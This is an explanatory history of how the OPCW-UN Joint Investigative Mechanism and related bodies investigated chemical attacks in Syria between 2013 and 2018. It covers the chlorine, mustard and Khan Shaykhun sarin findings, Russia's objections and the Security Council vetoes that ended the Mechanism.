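# How the OPCW and the UN Named the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria, and What It Changed

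## How alleged chemical attacks were handled before anyone could name the attacker

The Syrian civil war began in March 2011 and brought down President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In between, Syrians reported hundreds of chemical attacks. Two international bodies had the task of identifying the attackers: the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, from 2015 to 2017, and the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work in 2019. Diplomats call such a formal finding attribution. For the first four years of the war, no international chemical weapons inspector had a mandate to attribute attacks.

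Assad's army and air force fought a shifting collection of armed opposition groups, and both sides fought Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized much of eastern Syria in 2014. Russia and Iran backed Assad, while the United States, Britain, France, Turkey and several Gulf states backed parts of the opposition. Russia was also one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, along with Britain, China, France and the United States. Each of the five can veto a resolution, even if the other fourteen members support it. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Russia, Assad's main protector, could therefore block either measure against his government.

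An alleged chemical attack raises three questions: whether someone used a chemical as a weapon, who did it, and what should happen to them. Chemists and doctors can often answer the first from soil, blood and symptoms. Identifying the attacker takes evidence about munitions, aircraft and chains of command, and governments decide on any penalty. In Syria, different people dealt with each question, and until August 2015 no one was officially responsible for identifying the attacker.

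### What the Convention bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997. Under *Article I*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, to prepare militarily to use them, or to help anyone else do any of these things. It must also destroy any it already has.

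Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose chemical action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The Convention's schedules of named chemicals determine which substances inspectors monitor. In its public explainer *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW calls the purpose-based test the "general purpose criterion" and stresses that a chemical missing from the schedules can still be a weapon.

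Chlorine, which waterworks need, was the most important case in Syria. In *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend (2020) describe it as an uncontrolled substance that anyone can buy cheaply in bulk and store without special equipment. When inhaled, it turns into hydrochloric acid, and in extreme cases the victim's lungs fill with fluid and the victim drowns. It is heavier than air, so it sinks into the cellars where people shelter from ordinary shelling.

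A cylinder of chlorine at a water treatment plant is legal, but if a soldier rigs it to burst over a town, it becomes a chemical weapon and the soldier's government has broken the treaty. Because the breach depends on purpose and use, inspectors learn little from counting cylinders and have to get most of their evidence from the site of the attack.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention from The Hague, has three organs. *Article VIII*, on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out their powers. In the Conference of the States Parties, every member has one vote and none has a veto. The Conference seeks consensus on matters of substance, but if there is still none after a 24-hour pause, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The Executive Council has 41 members, whom the Conference elects by region for two-year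 terms, and it needs two-thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance. When there are doubts about compliance, the Council consults the state concerned and can ask it to remedy the situation by a set date. In grave and urgent cases, it takes the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government.

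Article VIII contains no procedure for identifying the person or military unit behind an attack. Inspectors must work as unintrusively as they can and protect the confidential information they come across. These rules suit what most OPCW inspectors usually do, which is visit the chemical plants and depots of states that have agreed to the visit, but they are poorly suited to a war in which the host government is a suspect.

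### The 2013 UN mission and the Ghouta attack

Syria was not a member of the OPCW when the allegations began. Its government first admitted to having chemical weapons on 23 July 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022*, and the first report of their use came from the city of Homs that December. On 19 March 2013, alleged attacks in Aleppo and near Damascus reportedly killed about 25 people. The government blamed the opposition and asked the UN to investigate. France and Britain also requested investigations, covering three alleged incidents. On 21 March, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced a mission under a 1987 General Assembly resolution, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization.

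The team then waited almost five months. In April Ban complained that Syria was holding up the inquiry by refusing to agree to its scope, and Assad did not agree until 14 August to let the inspectors in to look at three incidents. Their mandate allowed them to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

A week later, on 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. More than 1,000 people died, by Schneider and Lütkefend's account. The UN inspectors were already in the capital. Snipers fired on their convoy when they first set out for the area, and they could not reach every site, but they collected samples. On 16 September they reported traces of sarin in the surroundings and in the victims. Their final report, in December, covered seven alleged attacks and did not name a perpetrator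 for any of them. According to the Arms Control Association, the inspectors judged chemical weapons use likely in five of the seven, with sarin in four of those. They could not corroborate the allegation from Bahhariyeh, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

National governments assigned blame instead. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought it "highly likely" that the Assad government was responsible, the White House claimed "high confidence", and France published an assessment reaching the same conclusion. Assad called the accusation politically motivated, and Russian ministers blamed the rebels. The Western assessments may well have been right, but they came from the intelligence services of states that had taken sides and were debating air strikes. Anyone who distrusted those services had no neutral finding to consult.

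### The disarmament deal and its missing piece

The strikes did not happen that year. Britain's Parliament voted against taking part on 29 August, and two days later President Barack Obama, who had called chemical weapons use a red line the year before, said he would ask Congress to authorize them. On 9 September the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, suggested that Syria could avert an attack by giving up all its chemical weapons. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, formally proposed this the same day, and by 14 September the two men had agreed on a written framework. DW's *Deal struck on Syrian weapons* (2013) noted that Washington and Moscow had seldom agreed on Syria in the previous 30 months.

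The two countries' UN ambassadors circulated the terms in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives* (Churkin and Power, 2013). Syria was to list its weapons within a week. By November, inspectors were to finish their first visits and Syria was to destroy its production and mixing equipment. Everything else was to be eliminated in the first half of 2014, with most of it removed from the country if possible. Inspectors would have the right to enter any site. If Syria failed to comply, or if "anyone in Syria" used chemical weapons, the Security Council should impose measures under Chapter VII.

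Syria deposited its accession to the Convention on the day of the deal and became a full member on 14 October. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted the destruction timetable on 27 September. That evening, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including Russia, voted for resolution 2118 (United Nations, 2013). William Hague, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that it was the Council's first resolution on Syria in 17 months.

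The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) contains the text of the resolution, which bars Syria from using, making, keeping or transferring chemical weapons and requires it to give inspectors access to all sites and to the people they want to interview. In paragraph 15, the Council expressed its "strong conviction" that the individuals responsible for using such weapons should be held accountable. In paragraph 21, it decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter in the event of non-compliance or any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria.

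In practice, any sanction under paragraph 21 needed a further resolution, which Russia could veto, although the paragraph looks automatic and several ministers spoke that night as if it were. Lavrov, however, told the meeting that the Council had not adopted the text under Chapter VII, that it allowed no coercive measures, and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proven". Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, wanted a much tougher policy, but he too said that the Council would judge Syria's conduct and impose measures if necessary.

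The resolution also gave nobody the job of identifying attackers, although the Council had promised consequences for anyone who used chemical weapons and accountability for the individuals responsible, and Russia had insisted on complete proof. This weakness attracted less comment at the time. Luxembourg's foreign minister and Australia's representative wanted the Council to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor could have taken on the job, but the resolution contains no referral.

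The destruction of the chemical weapons that Syria had declared went fairly well, though it ran late. By the end of October 2013 Syria had destroyed or disabled all its declared production and mixing plants. A joint OPCW-UN mission, which ran from 16 October 2013 to 30 September 2014, oversaw the removal of the chemicals. Syria missed deadlines in December 2013 and in February and April 2014. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the stocks out of the port of Latakia, and the last 8 per cent left on 23 June 2014. By August the crew of an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, had neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea. Inspectors later found traces of chemical weapons that Syria had not declared.

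### Chlorine and the Fact-Finding Mission

On 11 April 2014, while the ships were still loading, residents of Kafr Zita, an opposition-held village in the north-west, reported a different kind of attack, with bombs filled with chlorine gas. According to Schneider and Lütkefend, it was during that spring's campaign in northern Hama, the area around the village, that the government settled on regular chlorine attacks against opposition towns, its method for the next four years. The disarmament deal had left the government with the means to do this. Syria could still buy and store chlorine for its water supply, so chlorine was not among the chemicals being shipped out.

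On 29 April the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced a Fact-Finding Mission, with the Syrian government's agreement. Like the UN team the year before, it had a mandate to determine whether someone had used a chemical as a weapon, but not who had done so. On 27 May a roadside bomb hit the lead vehicle of a convoy on its way to Kafr Zita, and gunmen detained some of the inspectors for a time. After that the team relied heavily on witnesses it could meet outside Syria, interviewing 37 of them in one round that summer. In June it concluded that there had been chlorine attacks, and in September it confirmed them.

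Witnesses reported helicopters. Kerry said in September that this "strongly points" to the Assad government, an inference that needs only one more premise, that no rebel group had helicopters. The inspectors could record what the witnesses had seen but could not conclude from it who was responsible.

States' reasons for keeping attribution out of the mandates have to be inferred from how the mandates came about. The most important was probably consent. Both teams needed the Syrian government's permission to enter, and a government that spent months haggling over the scope of a narrow inquiry was unlikely to admit one that might find it guilty. In 2013 each side was also accusing the other, so both Damascus and Paris could ask for a team that would only test for chemicals. Destroying the stockpile also required Syria's cooperation, since Syrians did the physical work while inspectors checked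 it, and the removal could go no faster than Damascus allowed. In February 2014, after a second missed deadline, Sigrid Kaag, who led the joint mission, told the Security Council that she did not believe Syria was stalling on purpose, and asked it to hurry. It is hard to imagine the same officials accusing their host of gas attacks that month. For Russia, a named culprit would have brought paragraph 21 into play against its ally.

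The bargain was defensible in 2013 because removing hundreds of tonnes of mustard agent and nerve agent precursors from a war zone very likely protected more people than a verdict on who was responsible, which the Security Council would not have enforced.

By the autumn of 2014, the case for leaving attackers unnamed was much weaker. The declared chemicals had left Syria, so the inspectors had less to lose by offending the government. Syria had also joined the Convention only months before the gas was released, and it was in plain breach of its promise never to use chemical weapons if its air force was responsible, but not if a rebel group was. The Executive Council's central task is to judge whether members comply, yet it had no official finding on who was responsible for the gravest possible violation. The UN Commission of Inquiry, which the Human Rights Council had set up in 2011 to investigate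 abuses in the war, had more freedom to assign blame, as it later did over four chlorine attacks in 2018. But it was a human rights inquiry, and neither the OPCW nor the Security Council had asked it to rule on Syria's obligations under the Convention.

The Security Council first tried a warning. On 6 March 2015 it condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and threatened action under Chapter VII if it happened again. Ten days later another chlorine attack hit Idlib province. In April doctors with knowledge of the recent attacks testified at the Council. The Arms Control Association cites a Human Rights Watch estimate from that month of more than 200 deaths from recent chlorine attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the 188 direct deaths that Schneider and Lütkefend give for opposition-held areas in a study written five years later. The lower figure seems safer. Medical workers in opposition-held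 areas also treated more than 5,000 people injured by the gas, which may be a better measure of the harm chlorine did.

The threat of March 2015 had the same weakness as paragraph 21. Members who wanted to carry it out first needed a body with the authority to say who had been flying the helicopters, and Russia could veto any Security Council resolution to create one.

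## The Joint Investigative Mechanism and its findings, 2015 to 2017

On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council (2015) adopted resolution 2235 by fifteen votes to none, setting up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for one year. Russia could have vetoed the resolution but voted for it. The mechanism had to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the individuals, entities, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria, including organisers and sponsors. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), the Council also reaffirmed that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if anyone violated its 2013 resolution.

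Russia probably supported the resolution largely because of its terms. The resolution covered every party to the war. The Syrian Government told the UN Security Council that its army had never used chemical weapons, and that Islamic State and the Nusrah Front, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, had used them against its soldiers and civilians. Russia could hope for findings against those groups, and it eventually got two against Islamic State. It also gave up little control. The Secretary-General had 20 days to propose terms of reference, which the Council then had to authorise. The mandate would lapse unless the Council renewed it, and any sanction would need another vote. Russia would also have found it awkward to oppose an inquiry into who was breaking the 2013 deal, which it had written with the United States.

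Resolution 2235 asked the investigators to identify the perpetrators "to the greatest extent feasible", so they could name an air force without naming the pilot if that was all they could establish. It obliged all parties in Syria to give them access to places, people and documents, but they had no power to compel anyone who refused.

Ban Ki-moon appointed a three-member Leadership Panel on 24 September 2015. Virginia Gamba of Argentina headed it, Adrian Neritani of Albania oversaw political work, and Eberhard Schanze of Germany oversaw investigations. The investigators worked from The Hague and the political staff from New York, with a liaison officer in Damascus. Full operations began on 13 November, more than three months into the Mechanism's first year.

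### How the investigators worked

Nobody had run an inquiry of this kind before, so the panel had to write its own rules, which it set out in the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016). The panel could take up an incident only after the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had found that a chemical had been used, or had probably been used, as a weapon. At the time, these findings covered incidents from April 2014 to September 2015. The panel could not investigate the 2013 Ghouta attack, which the earlier UN mission had investigated.

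The investigators chose nine of the eligible incidents based on how severe each attack was, how the attacker had delivered the chemical, and how much material they had to work with. This was sensible for a small team with a deadline, but the nine cases cannot show what share of all chemical attacks each side carried out. The investigators also accepted the Fact-Finding Mission's material "as is", without re-examining its sources or methods, so any mistake in it could pass into their own work.

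The team began its detailed investigation on 1 March 2016. For each case it listed the possible scenarios, including those governments had put forward, and then tried to establish the time, the weather, the point of impact, the munition, the means of delivery, the damage and the medical effects. It watched for circular reporting, where several accounts come from one source. Four outside forensic and defence institutes checked the time and location of key videos, and studied craters and weapon fragments. By August the team had gone through more than 8,500 pages of documents, 200 interview transcripts and 450 videos. It had not visited any of the nine sites, because the fighting made them too dangerous.

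The panel decided by consensus and had three grades of certainty:

- *Overwhelming evidence* was "highly convincing evidence to support a finding".
- *Substantial evidence* was "very solid evidence to support a finding".
- *Sufficient evidence* was credible and reliable evidence that allowed the panel to find that a party was involved in the use of chemicals as weapons.

If a case fell below the third grade, the panel reported that the evidence was insufficient. These loose definitions do not clearly distinguish "very solid" from "highly convincing" or refer to a legal standard such as the balance of probabilities. In practice the upper two grades hardly mattered, since the panel described its evidence or information as "sufficient" in all six of its attributions.

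| Place | Date | Agent | Finding | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zita | 11 April 2014 | Chlorine | Undecided | Third |
| Kafr Zita | 18 April 2014 | Chlorine | Undecided | Third and fourth |
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | Third |
| Al-Tamanah | 29–30 April 2014 | Chlorine (alleged) | Undecided | Third |
| Al-Tamanah | 25–26 May 2014 | Chlorine (alleged) | Undecided | Third |
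| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | Fourth |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | Third |
| Binnish | 24 March 2015 | Chlorine or similar | Undecided | Third and fourth |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Third |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Seventh |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | Seventh |

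### The chlorine cases

The Mechanism examined whether any rebel group could have flown the helicopters that witnesses reported. The government told the investigators that when it lost Taftanaz airbase, it left behind 15 helicopters, nine of them in working order. The investigators asked for any information about rebels using these helicopters and received none. Helicopters need spare parts and skilled mechanics, and Syria's air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed a rebel aircraft over the west of the country. The Mechanism found no evidence that any armed group had flown helicopters at the relevant times and places.

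The investigators also found no support for the claim that rebels had launched the devices from the ground with improvised "hell cannons". The weapons were barrel bombs, makeshift casings around cylinders or canisters, and experts estimated their weight at 350 to 400 kg. That was far too heavy for such cannons or for the small drones that some rebel groups had.

At Sarmin on 16 March 2015, a barrel bomb fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and killed the family of six inside. The damage was more consistent with a heavy object falling from a great height than with an explosion. Videos showed refrigerant canisters in the house and a purple substance on the floor. The government said it had flown no missions that day but provided no evidence, and witnesses and other sources placed a government helicopter over the town. At Talmenes, the government blamed a rebel projectile fired from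 the ground, but the panel rejected this explanation because it did not match the damage to the building.

The attack at Qmenas took place on the same day as the one at Sarmin, but the panel needed longer to reach a finding on it. In August 2016 it was satisfied that a government helicopter had dropped a device, but it could not tell whether the device held chlorine or explosives. By October it had accounts from two people nearby who had immediately noticed a strong smell, followed by coughing and a feeling of suffocation. Hospital information described patients whose clothes smelled of chlorine, and satellite images showed unhealthy vegetation at the impact point. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016) therefore attributed the attack to government forces.

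In its fourth report, the Mechanism came closest to identifying a military unit. The Talmenes helicopter had left Hama airbase. Two helicopters, flown by pilots whose call signs began with "Bravo", had left Humaymim airbase for Qmenas and Sarmin. Most of the helicopters at these bases belonged to the 63rd Helicopter Brigade, but the panel could not confirm who had commanded the squadrons.

Flight records might have settled that. The government had told the investigators that it had no flight plans for the operations in question. But Syria's observations on the third report, which Ja’afari (2016) sent to the Council in *Letter dated 10 October 2016 from the Permanent Representative*, mentioned a national committee that had reviewed flight plans from Hama and Humaymim. The panel asked which units had supplied them. A year later, it was still waiting for the results of the committee's investigation.

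The five undecided cases are good evidence that the panel did not automatically blame the government whenever chlorine and aircraft appeared together. One was the incident at Kafr Zita on 11 April 2014, which had led the OPCW to create the Fact-Finding Mission. Up to 150 people may have been exposed to chlorine there. The government admitted bombing a house that day and said a Nusrah Front commander used it to store chlorine. The investigators could not confirm any of the five alleged impact sites, and people had taken away the weapon fragments. For the attack a week later, the panel could not rule out that an ordinary bomb had struck chemicals on the ground.

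In Binnish the investigators had a canister with traces of chlorine and a record of who had held it since its discovery, but they could not connect it to an exact time or place of attack. The Fact-Finding Mission had been highly confident that someone had used chlorine in the village of Al-Tamanah, and the panel was supposed to start from the mission's conclusions. But witnesses contradicted each other about whether anyone had used chemicals there, and the panel could neither confirm nor exclude a chemical attack in April 2014.

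Some of the footage the investigators received was labelled as showing a chemical attack but showed other places or conventional explosions, and at some sites someone appeared to have brought in fragments from elsewhere. This damages the credibility of some opposition sources. The three findings against the government are somewhat more persuasive, however, because the investigators had looked for such problems and dropped cases in which they could not resolve them.

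### The findings against Islamic State

On 21 August 2015 about 50 artillery shells hit Marea, a rebel-held town north of Aleppo. Several contained sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. The fire came from the east or south-east, where Islamic State was advancing. The panel concluded that Islamic State alone had the ability, motive and means to carry out the attack.

The Umm Hawsh investigation came after the Council extended the Mechanism for a second year in resolution 2319, on 17 November 2016. The Council also encouraged the Mechanism to consult UN counter-terrorism bodies about chemical weapons held by armed groups. Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat, replaced Gamba as head in April 2017. The other panel members were Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl.

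Syria had reported the attack on Umm Hawsh, a village that the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led coalition, had captured from Islamic State two weeks earlier. One mortar shell hit a woman's house. She and a neighbour spent about four hours scrubbing away the oily liquid from the shell with laundry detergent, and both were hospitalised with severe blisters. The next day, a second shell lodged in a pavement. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) argues by elimination that Islamic State was responsible. The shells had a range of only 1 to 2 km, and government troops were almost 9 km away, so only Islamic State and the coalition were close enough to fire them. The pavement shell had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State held positions, and the coalition was unlikely to have shelled a village it was defending.

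By-products in the mustard gave the finding a little support. They indicated the Levinstein process, a fairly simple production method that the panel had already found to be within Islamic State's capacity. But the homeowner had thrown away the shell that hit her house, and the damage to the wall was consistent with a wide range of firing directions. The finding is convincing mainly because no other plausible attacker was within range.

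The Umm Hawsh finding is a useful comparison for Khan Shaykhun because the Mechanism did not visit either site. The Fact-Finding Mission examined items from the Umm Hawsh attack at a Syrian government research centre, and a Russian chemical defence team's findings helped to confirm where the pavement shell had landed. Any objection to evidence that the inspectors did not collect themselves therefore applies to the Umm Hawsh finding too.

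### Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017

Khan Shaykhun, a town of about 16,000 people in Idlib province, lay in territory dominated by the Nusrah Front and its allies. They had launched an offensive towards the city of Hama two weeks before the attack, and government forces were pushing them back. Between 6.30 and 7 a.m. on 4 April, sarin spread from a crater in a road in the north of the town. The Fact-Finding Mission counted about 100 dead and at least 200 survivors of acute poisoning. The United States launched missiles at Sha'irat airbase three days after the attack, more than six months before the Mechanism named anyone responsible for it.

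Mulet told the Security Council that his team had examined eight scenarios, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). Three remained after the early work: an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb, someone had released sarin on the ground to incriminate the government, or an air strike had hit a rebel chemical store.

The evidence counted against the third. One alleged store was a house that an armed group had taken over. An expert thought a fuel-air bomb had damaged it, and the Syrian government's own samples from the site contained no sarin. The other alleged store, on the eastern edge of town, was supposedly an ammunition depot but appeared to be a medical post where victims of that morning's attack had received treatment. The government said it struck there at around noon, hours after people had begun to die.

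A satellite image from 3 April showed no crater in the road. Photographs and videos from the following morning showed one about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep, with a bent piece of metal sticking out. Three specialist institutes and two explosives experts studied the images. A metal cabinet 3 to 5 metres away had no significant holes. The crater had no raised rim, the surrounding tarmac had few cracks, and metal was embedded deep in the ground. These features suggested a heavy, liquid-filled bomb with a small bursting charge. One expert estimated that it weighed 300 to 450 kg and had fallen from between 4,000 and 10,000 metres.

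The crater also contained a filler cap with two plugs. According to information the Mechanism received, this design matched only Syrian chemical aerial bombs.

The French and American governments said a Syrian Su-22 fighter-bomber had taken off from Sha'irat and passed over Khan Shaykhun at 6.37 and 6.46 a.m. Another map available to the Mechanism showed an aircraft coming no closer to the town than about 5 km. The Syrian logbooks listed two missions at the right time, but against other targets, 8 and 18 km from the town. One of the pilots said he had come no nearer to the town than 7 to 9 km and had carried conventional bombs. The Mechanism never interviewed the other pilot, who according to the Syrian government had since been shot down and was missing. A weapons expert judged that a pilot could have hit the town from those distances, depending on altitude, speed and flight path.

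The government's account also changed. In April it announced that its aircraft had bombed Khan Shaykhun around midday. An air force representative later told the Mechanism that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

Two witnesses had filmed smoke plumes over the town between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m., and both recordings captured the sound of an aircraft and an explosion. None of the plumes rose from the sarin crater. The evidence linking an aircraft to that crater was the weakest part of the case. The investigators established that Syrian aircraft were in the air nearby and that someone was bombing the town, but they found no specific information to confirm or rule out that a Su-22 from Sha'irat had attacked Khan Shaykhun.

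Hospital records for 247 patients showed 57 of them being admitted at 6.00, 6.20 or 6.40 a.m., before the investigators believed the attack had happened. Other entries showed ten patients arriving at 7 a.m. at a hospital 125 km away. The Mechanism did not investigate these discrepancies and said it could not tell whether they resulted from staging or from careless record-keeping in chaotic conditions.

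The Mechanism should have tried to explain why some patients were recorded as admitted before the attack, since critics were likely to question those records. The early admissions are as hard to reconcile with a bomb on the ground as with one dropped from the air, because neither could have made anyone ill before it went off. They would support the theory that the attack was staged only if the entries were fabricated or reflected a separate release earlier that morning. Symptoms and treatment across more than ten medical facilities were consistent with large-scale sarin poisoning.

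One patient's test results also conflicted. The blood was negative for sarin, but the urine was positive for a breakdown product. Medical experts called that combination impossible, and the Mechanism thought contamination during sampling was the most likely cause. Some rescue footage also looked odd, including chest compressions on a patient lying face down. The panel concluded that none of these irregularities undermined its main findings.

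Sarin can be made by the binary route, which mixes methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF) with isopropanol, a common alcohol. The Khan Shaykhun sarin had been made this way, with hexamine added. Impurities from the manufacture of DF carry over into the sarin, so a laboratory can compare the sarin from an attack with a known stock of DF. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF when it removed the stockpile in 2014, and a laboratory analysed five of them for the Mechanism.

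All five stockpile samples contained an impurity that the Mechanism called phosphorus hexafluoride, or PF6, and so did samples from Khan Shaykhun. Experiments showed that PF6 forms when producers make DF with hydrogen fluoride, but not when they use another common ingredient. Long storage does not create PF6, nor does distillation remove it. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When chemists made sarin from DF containing phosphorus oxychloride, it had two further families of impurities, isopropyl phosphates and isopropyl phosphorofluoridates, which were both also found at Khan Shaykhun.

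Hydrogen fluoride is corrosive and dangerous to handle, so its use suggested production in something like a chemical plant. The Mechanism concluded that the DF had very probably come from Syria's original stockpile. It believed the combination of markers was unique, but it described no comparison with DF that other countries had made by the same method. Some of the markers also appeared in an initial screening of earlier sarin attacks in Syria, which the Mechanism thought worth further study.

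The match identified the source of the precursor, but the Mechanism said explicitly that it did not identify the person who released the sarin. Syria had supposedly surrendered its whole stock by June 2014, so either the government had kept some back or somebody had taken it. Given the crater evidence and the aircraft, the first explanation is much simpler. The panel said it was "confident" that the Syrian Arab Republic was responsible, but it did not name a pilot or a commander.

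### Russia's objections

The Mechanism submitted its report on 26 October 2017, two days after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. Russia rejected the findings as illegitimate and demanded substantial reform of the process (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). On 2 November Mikhail Ulyanov, head of the Russian Foreign Ministry's arms control department, disputed the findings at a press conference in Moscow. The main technical complaints were that the investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun, that other people had collected the samples, and that the evidence better fitted a bomb set off on the ground.

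The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism defended its decision not to visit the site, saying there was little left to inspect. People had disturbed the crater after the attack and later filled it with concrete. The Nusrah Front controlled the town, the fighting continued, and a visit could have endangered witnesses who had cooperated. The panel agreed that an early visit would have been valuable, but judged that the likely gain no longer justified the risk.

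The team visited Sha'irat airbase in October, where it checked logbooks and photographed munitions but took no samples. It reasoned that it had little chance of finding traces of a single chemical bomb on a base of about 10 square km unless someone could tell the inspectors where to look. This reasoning is sound to a point, because a negative result would have proved almost nothing. But the inspectors were already there, and taking a few samples would have required little effort. It would have deprived Russia of an argument, and a positive result would have been very hard for Damascus to explain.

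The complaint about samples is stronger. Unidentified people had removed the bomb fragments from the crater, and the Mechanism accepted that the lack of a chain of custody reduced their value as evidence. But the evidence for sarin did not come only from opposition sources. The OPCW said in a statement republished by SCM (2017), a Syrian press freedom group, that the Fact-Finding Mission had also considered samples from the Syrian government. The government itself reported that traces of sarin remained around the crater ten days after the attack. Anyone planting false samples would also have needed sarin with the right impurities, which in practice meant access to Syria's own DF. The stockpile samples used for the comparison came from the OPCW's own collection.

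Syria set out the ground-bomb theory in a written report to the Mechanism, proposing an explosive charge of no more than 10 kg beside a 25-litre container of sarin. Syria argued that the crater was the wrong shape for an aerial bomb, that parts such as the tail were missing, and that someone had planted the metal fragments. The experts replied that 10 kg of TNT on the road surface would have done much more damage nearby, and that the protruding metal was too large and too deeply buried. No witness had seen anyone place a device, but one remembered waking to explosions at about 7 a.m. with no aircraft overhead. The Mechanism did not rule the theory out completely.

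Syria also argued that sarin could have lingered for ten days only if a badly prepared charge had failed to disperse it. The Mechanism calculated that an aerial bomb would hold 150 to 250 litres and leave 10 to 15 per cent on the ground, or 15 to 37.5 litres. It concluded that this was more than a 25-litre device would leave. But a small device leaves a larger share of its contents behind, and at 60 per cent it would leave 15 litres, the lowest figure for the bomb, so lingering sarin is weak evidence for either side.

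The crater is much harder to explain with the ground-bomb theory. The attackers would have had to obtain sarin made from government DF, set off a charge that left the nearby cabinet intact, and bury large pieces of a bomb casing in the road without leaving tool marks, all before the first cameras arrived at about 8 a.m.

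## The Russian vetoes and the move of attribution to the OPCW, 2017 to 2018

Five weeks before the Khan Shaykhun attack, the Security Council voted on whether to punish anyone for the attacks the Mechanism had already attributed. The Council now had neutral findings against both government forces and Islamic State, and could carry out its promise to impose measures under Chapter VII.

France and Britain circulated a draft sanctions resolution in mid-December 2016. According to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2017), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, Russia replied in early January with a draft that did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Russian draft noted that allegations against the Syrian government had decreased, and it emphasised armed groups. France and Britain adopted some of its wording but kept the sanctions.

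The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* describes the draft put to the vote on 28 February 2017. The resolution would have required every UN member to freeze the assets of 21 named Syrian individuals, companies and organisations, and to refuse the individuals entry. It would also have banned selling those on the list arms or materials for delivering chemical weapons, including chlorine. A new committee could have added names. Nine Security Council members voted in favour, the minimum for adopting a resolution, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

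Russia's representative, Vladimir Safronkov, said the Mechanism had relied on uncorroborated evidence and "suspicious sources". He argued that the sponsors wanted to prepare the ground for regime change, and that an embargo on helicopters and spare parts would weaken Syria's fight against terrorism. China argued that investigations were continuing and that sanctions would disrupt a ceasefire and a new round of peace talks.

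Egypt's and Ethiopia's objections were harder to dismiss. Egypt pointed out that the Mechanism had accused none of the 21 people and organisations on the list, and that the Council normally sets up a committee to assess the evidence before it names anyone. This was a fair criticism, because the Mechanism had attributed the attacks only to "Syrian government forces". Ethiopia noted that the Mechanism had claimed only "sufficient information", which fell short even of its own lowest grade, "sufficient evidence". Egypt might have supported a draft that set up a committee and left the list empty. Russia would probably still have voted against it, since it had repeatedly opposed punitive measures against the Syrian government in any form.

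The Council had commissioned the findings, extended the investigators' mandate after receiving them, and then declined to act on them. Italy's ambassador, Sebastiano Cardi, told the meeting that "just identifying the perpetrators is not enough". Nine months later the Council could no longer identify them.

### Three vetoes on renewal

The Mechanism's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. Between October 2017 and April 2018, the Council voted on four drafts to extend the mandate and two to replace the Mechanism, and adopted none.

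| Date | Draft | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | US: renewal for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | US: renewal for a year, revised | 11–2–2 | Russia vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Russia and China, tabled by Bolivia: renewal with changes | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Japan: renewal for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia vetoed |
| 10 April 2018 | US: new mechanism | 12–2–1 | Russia vetoed |
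| 10 April 2018 | Russia: new mechanism, with the Council assigning responsibility | 7 against | Not adopted |

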